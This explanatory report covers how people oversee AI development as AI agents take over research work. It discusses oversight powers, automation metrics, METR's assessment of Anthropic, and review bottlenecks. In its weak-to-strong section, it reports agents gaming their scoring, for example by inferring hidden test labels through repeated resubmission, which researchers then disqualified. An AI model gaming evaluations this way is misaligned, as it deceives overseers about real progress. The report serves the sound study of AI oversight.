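# Human oversight of AI development when AI systems do most of the work

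## How AI systems improve other AI systems with few people involved

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI by writing code, running experiments and training models. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. From 2023, staff pasted in short snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025, agents (AI models that use tools to take many actions towards a goal) wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, the agents ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents.

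If this trend continues far enough, it will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without needing people. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions expect.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* includes this condition, but the philosopher David Chalmers's quotation of Good in *The Singularity* (2010) ends just before it. Chalmers added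 a different condition, that each step of the argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, the last of which includes human oversight where it works.

Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into model development, while others mean full autonomy. The same article says Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research, under human supervision. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalls a working group that immediately had to ask whether the term still applies if people must approve the steps or keep supplying hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*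 (2026) describes the process as happening across a whole system of agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. The paper says that anyone using the term should specify how much human involvement remains and where. That is the useful question for an overseer, and answering it requires examining each step of the work.

### One cycle, step by step

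A cycle is one round of proposing a change, making it, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. Most changes are small. Dean Ball's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research as mostly a grind for small gains from work such as adjusting a model's architecture, improving training data and speeding up internal tools.

Someone overseeing this work can hold four separate powers, all of which people had automatically when they did the work themselves. They can see the work, which means knowing what changed and what resulted well enough to judge it. They can approve it, which means the work must wait for their consent. They can halt work already under way, and they can reverse it by restoring what was there before. A person can have one of these powers without the others. For example, an engineer may be able to cancel any job on a computing cluster, but that power is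 useless if nobody notices the job that needs cancelling.

| Step | See | Approve | Halt | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Staff argued over proposals | Managers granted people and computing time | Managers dropped the project | Managers moved the resources elsewhere |
| Proposing a change | A researcher explained the idea to colleagues | A team lead agreed to try it | The researcher gave it up | Nothing yet to undo |
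| Writing the code | The author knew it and a colleague read it | The colleague accepted it | The colleague blocked it | Engineers restored the old version |
| Running the experiment | The researcher watched the logs | Whoever ran the cluster granted machines | The researcher killed the job | The researcher went back to a saved copy |
| Judging the result | The team read outputs as well as scores | The team agreed to keep the change | The team refused to build on it | The team withdrew the finding and redid later work |
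| Training a successor | A team followed the run for weeks | Leadership signed off on the recipe and cost | The team paused the run | The team retrained, at great expense |
| Using it inside the company | Staff noticed odd behaviour | Someone decided who got access | Someone cut off access | Staff returned to the older model |

People have kept the largest role at the top of the table, where each decision now affects far more work than it used to. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. Ball adds that if computing power stays scarce, bureaucracy and office politics will still determine who gets it, and that process is much harder to automate than coding. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that researchers at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, set the goals, guide the agent by chat and review its output before deciding what comes next.

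The work of proposing changes is shifting from people to AI systems. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had sent a session down an unproductive path, showed Claude models only what came before, and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The results support using an agent as a second opinion for a stuck researcher, but provide little evidence for letting it pick the experiments.

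Coding is the part of AI development that has moved furthest toward automation. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since good engineers had written the code, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds. Developers can easily undo changes because they keep every old version of their code, so people lose the ability to see what AI systems are changing before they lose the ability to reverse it.

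The agent may also monitor an experiment once it is running. MiniMax's M2.7 model reads the logs of training runs, diagnoses odd readings, fixes code and adjusts settings, and so does 30% to 50% of the team's daily work on each iteration. A person can still stop the run, but may learn of a reason to do so only from the agent that is already repairing it.

An evaluator, which can be a test, a metric or a judging model, decides whether a change counts as an improvement. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the fullest public example of agents taking over this step. It describes four rounds of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training) on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks, with no person intervening between the initial set-up and the final submission. In each round, eight agents tried different changes, a collector agent summarised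 their results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the plan for the next round. The finished model scored 0.86 on a public competition leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

Beforehand, though, people checked the starting code, the data pipeline and the evaluation code, and wrote standing rules that the meta agent could read but not edit. Every round started from the checked copy of the code, and no winning recipe ever overwrote it. Shi and colleagues did this to keep results comparable, but it also meant people could still reverse the agents' changes. The standing rules made the outside leaderboard the final authority. So when agents pushed the internal score to a record 0.93–0.94 while the leaderboard score stayed at 0.84–0.85, the meta agent changed its plan and stopped trying to raise the internal score.

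Mistakes are harder to undo once they affect the training of a successor model, one that an earlier model helped to make. Developers can restore an old version of a file in minutes, but if a flaw in the training data or method reaches the finished model, they have to train it again, which is expensive. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that nobody may be able to detect such a flaw.

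The cycle is complete when the developer uses the successor on its own projects. This internal deployment often precedes any public release. Bodkin and colleagues give Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples, and point out that rules which take effect at public release therefore do not cover the risks of automated research. Even after a developer withdraws a model at this stage, the code it wrote, the data it filtered and the conclusions it reached stay in use until someone looks for them.

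Human approval can also become a formality. Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless." Conitzer compares the problem to that of a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple tool in a familiar setting, Conitzer argues, people will find it hard to push back when a superhuman AI vouches for its even more capable successor.

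### When many agents work at once

The table is based on the assumption that each step has an owner. That assumption becomes less reliable once agents start other agents and share what they find. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds to thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues, who quote this description, report that Cherny said Anthropic was one stage below this and pushing towards it.

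Suppose one agent reports on a shared forum that removing a certain kind of training data helps. A second agent adopts the filter, and a third copies the second one's code and delegates the tuning to a fourth. By morning, a dozen experiments depend on the first report, though no person decided to adopt the filter. Stopping the first agent would not undo this, because the others already have its finding. To reverse the change, someone must trace everything built on it, and separate logs of each agent's actions will not show how the experiments are connected.

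Amazon's researchers first tried a design that copied a human team, with a data agent, a training agent and an evaluation agent handing work to one another. It failed partly because each agent built on another's unfinished output and inherited accidental variation along with the intended change, so the results were no longer comparable. The design that worked used eight identical agents with no memory from one round to the next. One of them reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance. Keeping the agents independent makes results much easier to trace, but it prevents them from learning from each other within a round.

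Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much the AI did, even if it took hundreds of agent runs. They ask that the responsible people be able to explain all of the work between them, though no one person has to explain every part. But everyone on a team could accept a result that none of them can explain.

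### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents that shared information with one another worked on a real research problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the experiment in plainer terms.

The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model with half a billion parameters acts as teacher and labels training examples, making many mistakes. A student model with four billion parameters learns from those labels. The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

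PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose a weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80%. If the same student gets 65% when trained on the weak teacher's answers, it has gained 5 of the possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat replies, where the task was to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a forum for sharing findings, a common store for code, and a remote server that scored any predictions they submitted. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work. This cost about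 $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working round the clock for a week could put in only 336 hours, and these two were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search as well as measuring its results. Their results on new material are better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, the latter still about twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding.

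The result did not carry over to a production-scale model. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training infrastructure, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tried there as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Neither account reports a production test of the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect their own implementation was at fault, but they also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data where they found them.

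People chose the problem, the data and the scoring rule, and gave each agent a vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress. But results got worse when the researchers gave more detailed instructions, prescribing a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing, because agents left alone would run a small trial before committing to a larger one. This complicates oversight, since the breaks between fixed steps are the natural places for a person to check or approve the work.

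Nobody approved individual experiments. The researchers could follow the work on a dashboard and in logs kept outside the sandboxes, and they say they could still understand the agents' ideas in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They controlled the work mostly through rules and setup they had decided in advance, and the agents found gaps in these. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student pick it, ignoring the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were meant to assess and got the answer from the results. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, but agents worked out the labels for the five examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these methods.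 They caught and disqualified the entries, but this required people to check the agents' methods as well as their scores.

### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

The experiment improved a training method against a yardstick that people had fixed. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, call this bounded self-refinement: the system gets better as measured by a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement the system also changes the criteria, or the machinery of improvement itself, and nothing outside holds it in place. The survey grades separately how closed a loop is, according to who validates each improvement:

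- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews each change.
- Human-on-the-loop: an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a proof checker, picks the improvements, while people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy.
- Closed loop: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review.

People can still set limits on an AI improvement loop that runs without human review. Amazon's system ran four rounds this way, but its meta agent could not edit the standing rules or the leaderboard. MiniMax's M2.7 spent 100 unattended rounds rewriting the software scaffold it uses for programming, a task people had given it, and gained 30% on the company's in-house evaluations. Without human review, overseers no longer approve each change and can't see most of what the system does. Letting the system also change how its results are measured is worse, because people can then no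 longer tell whether there is anything to halt or reverse.

Nearly all the surveyed papers describe bounded work with a human on the loop. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of checking research judgement automatically. One part of that judgement that can be tested is the ability to assess a direction somebody has already proposed. In a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, twelve leading models were too optimistic to serve as a first filter. There is no comparable test for deciding which questions to ask, or for noticing when a question is no longer worth pursuing. An agent could post rising scores, without corrupting its evaluator, on a problem that its developer should have dropped months ago.

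Good's argument requires an improver that gets better at improving, and there is little evidence of one so far. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a separate team, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), examined 114 studies and found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. A swap test checks this claim directly by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what each produces. Only 4 of the 26 studies made this comparison. Rising scores alone do not show that the improver got better, because a loop whose improver never changes can also produce them, so the Amazon leaderboard result is so far evidence only of a better model.

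An AI system that is better at improving AI might still not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need more computing power than is available. Economists Whitfill and Wu, whose work the 1,250-paper survey summarises, studied four leading developers from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite results from two economic models. In one, research labour can substitute for computing power, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more of it. In the other, which accounts for the scale of the largest experiments, the shortage of computing power holds progress back.

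All these counts come from published papers. Any process in which AI systems improve other AI systems with almost no human involvement would be inside the leading companies, and outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish.

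## Measuring how much of AI development runs without people

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to follow the pace of work inside a leading developer. It measured AI's share of the work using a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

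### Automation levels

Epoch AI argues in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that the trend lines often used to forecast AI progress track what is easy to measure rather than what people want to know, which is how close AI is to doing AI research itself. O\*NET is a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks, and economists use such lists to track automation. Epoch AI made a similar list for research at a leading AI company, with more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. It based the list on published literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

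The scale starts at AL0, where AI has no part in the task. AI assists at AL1, collaborates at AL2, and leads at AL3. At AL4 it does most of the task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works entirely on its own.

Unlike Epoch, which rated the tasks from outside, Anthropic used its own records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at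 the "AI collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated reports written by another copy of Claude. Using a separate copy as the judge keeps the first from grading its own report, but both may misread a work log in the same way. Having people re-rate a random sample of the tasks would show how far to trust the other ratings.

The index counts tasks that have passed a threshold, so its rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also needs careful reading. If many tasks sit just below "AI leads", a slightly better model can push them over at once, and the index will jump even though each task changed only a little. Extrapolating from this rise is therefore risky. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), did so and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and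 plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But reaching AL5 means removing the last person from a task, and data on how quickly tasks reach "AI leads" can't show how quickly that will happen.

Any overall share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If deciding what the next model should be counts the same as repairing a plotting script, a developer could automate 95% of its tasks and leave every important decision to people, or automate only 30% but include the most important decisions. An overseer would learn more from a breakdown by step than from the total.

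The levels also do not show whether anybody is supervising. AL4 assumes that people supervise, but a task could be AL4 whether an engineer reads everything the agent produces or approves it all unread.

### Code, agent hours and finished tasks

Developers have published simpler figures for longer, such as Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, which rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% now. That share is close to its ceiling, so it will barely change however much more autonomous the agents become. A line also counts the same whether an engineer dictated the design or never saw it.

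OpenAI has counted hours instead. Its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run and doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends all night on a broken experiment raises the figure as much as one that finds something. The figure is still useful for planning oversight because it shows roughly how much activity each researcher would have to follow.

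OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) takes a broader approach, tracking inputs, research activity, researchers' views of AI, and outputs. Inputs include agent use compared with the cost of human labour and how researchers spend their time, while outputs include code changed, experiments run and a capability index. The most useful results show how much the agents' performance varies by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models.

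So the average of 46% describes neither kind of work well. It also measures what agents can finish alone, which may be more or less than a developer lets them do. The high score on training-run checks gives developers a strong incentive to give those checks to agents, which makes people less likely to notice for themselves that a run has gone wrong.

A different problem with capability tests is that models outgrow them. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. By November,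 the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Even if a developer published all these figures, an outsider would not know whether its staff were keeping up with the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to address this. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. It distinguishes how much oversight the work needs (oversight demand), how much the developer could provide (oversight capacity), and how much the developer actually provides. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight provided.

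Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a week, and 200 of them are risky enough to need a person's review. The staff have the time and knowledge to review 150 but review only 90, so 110 risky changes go unreviewed. Fifty of those are beyond the staff's capacity, and reviewing them would take more reviewers or better tools. The staff could have reviewed the other 60 but didn't because of cost, haste or neglect, and hiring more people would not fix that.

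Automation can widen or narrow the gap, so the level of automation doesn't measure it. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs, that a company can watch them continuously in a way employees would not accept, and that researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review. But agents also produce more work to check, and some of it may be harder to understand. Researchers who stop writing code may lose the close knowledge they need to spot errors, and the company may employ fewer of them. If progress speeds up, each decision to build a new model also leads to a larger jump in capability. The time saved may not improve oversight either, because researchers can spend it on making models more capable, which creates more to oversee.

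The metrics vary a good deal in how much work they require from a developer:

| Metric | What an overseer could learn from it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI is deciding matters where mistakes cost most | Among the easiest |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do without asking anyone | Among the easiest |
| Researcher time allocation | Whether staff still spend hours on review | Fairly easy, with some set-up |
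| Headcount, distribution of computing power, and capital's share of research spending | Whether the developer is replacing researchers with machines | Fairly easy |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems work against the controls on them | Somewhat more |
| Retrospectives on oversight | How many defects got past review | The most |

Chan and colleagues want developers to combine these metrics. If AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become rarer, the change may be harmless. If AI's role and the defect rate rise together, there is cause for alarm. For sensitive metrics, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Unfortunately, the metric that requires the most effort is also the only one in the table that directly tests whether review works. A developer that starts with the easy metrics, as Chan and colleagues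 sensibly suggest, could stop there without learning whether its review works.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The amount of oversight needed depends partly on how fast models are improving. If progress becomes twice as fast, overseers have half as long to understand each model before the next improvement of the same size arrives. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed of progress, and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

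*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and called its access unprecedented. But it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

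METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

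Bot Mutiny also reports how much this estimate depends on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and the low end is hardly an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It added that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that their link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

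Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate of progress. That interpretation is much harder to defend given the scores of unreleased models. An overseer who sees a model's scores only at its public release therefore measures the pace of progress late, and perhaps wrongly.

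METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic could therefore be moving twice as fast while people are still involved in all of the most important work.

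Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not have resolved the uncertainty, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

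Bot Mutiny records two other problems. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's September release includes figures on that division for one week in July, but the public has no outside check of them.

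The size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards) contains a threshold for it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, and said that exceeding two was plausible but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator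 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic has told US securities regulators that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can establish whether the company is above or below 2.0. A threshold like this needs a rule for what to do when the measurement is inconclusive, and the cautious rule is to act once crossing it becomes plausible.

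### How large is the speed-up?

People who doubt the larger claims have good reason to distrust the volume of code as evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, standard economic models all give a researcher speed-up of more than two from coding agents alone. Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about the quality and concision of the code. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase is equivalent to less than a threefold increase in code written by people.

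Staff estimates are the other kind. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier survey by the company, thought the results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the wording and people's general difficulty in judging such things. There is also confusion about what the question means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists four things that "uplift" could refer to:

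- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now
- how many times more staff the company would need, without AI, to be as productive
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

Different measures of AI's contribution can give very different numbers. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured as time saved on the work done, that is a huge gain. But Anthropic offers it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it was worth much less to the company than four years of its engineers' time. The March poll partly avoided this problem by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. Automation levels describe the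 fraction of work that AI does, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, warns that this fraction is hard to convert into any of the other measures. An AI that does 90% of the work may be far less useful than one that makes everyone ten times faster.

Low estimates have problems too. After Mythos Preview appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times faster. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's forecast for overall progress, though its most conservative analysis isn't.

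Computing power is a more serious limit than judging by staff estimates would suggest, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research puts this into a rough formula:

speed of algorithmic progress = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Each term is a multiple of its value without AI. If researchers work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Better algorithms account for around two thirds of AI progress in this model, and larger training runs account for the rest. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). For overall progress to be twice as fast, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

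Greenblatt admits that the exponents are uncertain, and that the exponent on researchers' speed could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.7. Researchers would need to be only about 3.7 times faster to double progress if it is 0.7, but about 21 times faster if it is 0.3. So nobody could tell from even a perfect staff survey how fast a developer's models were improving without also knowing how much its experiments depended on computing power.

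Cotra works in the other direction, starting from METR's doubling. If overall progress is twice as fast without extra growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times faster. If labour and experiments matter about equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times faster. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at the new speed. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

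That looks like a striking match, but I would not put much weight on it, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

These staff reports have all the faults described above, and each step of the calculation multiplies one rough guess by another. Redwood Research's formula, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, gives a figure of about four if AI accounts for only 80% of the doubling.

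The limit on computing power therefore explains why a large speed-up for researchers produces a much smaller speed-up for models. It does not count against METR's estimate, because the benchmark scores come from models that Anthropic built under that limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so it is harder to say whether the limit will tighten.

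The remaining objection is that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice matters most. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that Claude already does well at the incremental work in between. It concludes that progress can speed up even if Claude never develops good research judgement. METR's findings support this claim about speed, since the pace of progress roughly doubled without AI taking over the most important parts of training. The speedup is still a concern for oversight, because people who keep the important decisions must make them more often, about work they know less well.

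### What an overseer should ask for

An overseer should ask for automation levels separately for each step of the development cycle, from choosing goals to using the new model inside the company, and people should re-rate a random sample of the tasks. For every step where AI leads, the developer should also supply the agents' permission list, which shows where work must wait for a person, and a record of how much time staff spent on review, which shows whether anybody is looking at the rest of the work.

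To track the pace of progress, the overseer needs scores for unreleased models and the results of every reasonable analysis, not only the preferred one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they do AI research, so loss can only supplement benchmark scores.

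When a developer says that AI has made its staff several times more productive, the overseer should ask for the exact survey question, who answered it, and what the respondents took "uplift" to mean. Code volume and agent hours are worth collecting to estimate how much there is to review, but they are poor evidence of speed or autonomy.

The most valuable request is for a retrospective, which means thoroughly examining a sample of AI-written work that passed review months ago and counting the defects that reviewers missed. A team can log many hours of review and keep its permission lists short but still let serious defects through, and a retrospective can reveal this. It is expensive, and a developer under pressure will want to put it off.

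## Working out how much human review can cover

A retrospective can show how many defects reviewers missed. That number depends heavily on their workload, which at Anthropic is growing much faster than the staff.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a process:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. Suppose engineers used to spend 90% of their time writing code and running experiments, and 10% reviewing each other's work. AI speeds up the 90%, while each review takes as long as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the work as a whole would be at most ten times faster, because review would still take a tenth of the original time.

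| How many times faster AI makes the other work | Overall speed-up | Share of time that goes on review | Extra speed from halving review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1.0 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18% | 10% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 47% | 31% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 85% | 74% |

The last column shows why teams come under more pressure to cut review. Before AI, a team that halved its reviewing became only 5% faster, which was hardly worth the risk. Once AI does everything else fifty times faster, the same cut makes the team 74% faster.

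Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the company produced more code. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's guide to software development for companies that use its coding agents, says that when a security team stays the same size while agents multiply the amount of code, "either the review queue builds or code ships under-reviewed." The guide recommends several layers of AI review and keeps human review for regulated and critical code, so which code humans review depends partly on how a company decides what is critical.

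Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week and has 50 hours for review, or half an hour per change. If its output rises eightfold, as the amount of code merged per engineer did at Anthropic, and the team doesn't grow, it has 800 changes to review in the same 50 hours. It can review 100 properly, which is 12.5% coverage, and leave 700 unread, or it can look at all 800 for less than four minutes each. Reviewing everything properly would take 400 hours, a full week's work for ten people. Skimming looks much better in the records because every change has a reviewer's name next to it.

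### Signs that people are reading less

Public code from AI projects shows a pattern much like skimming. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. The sample has between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

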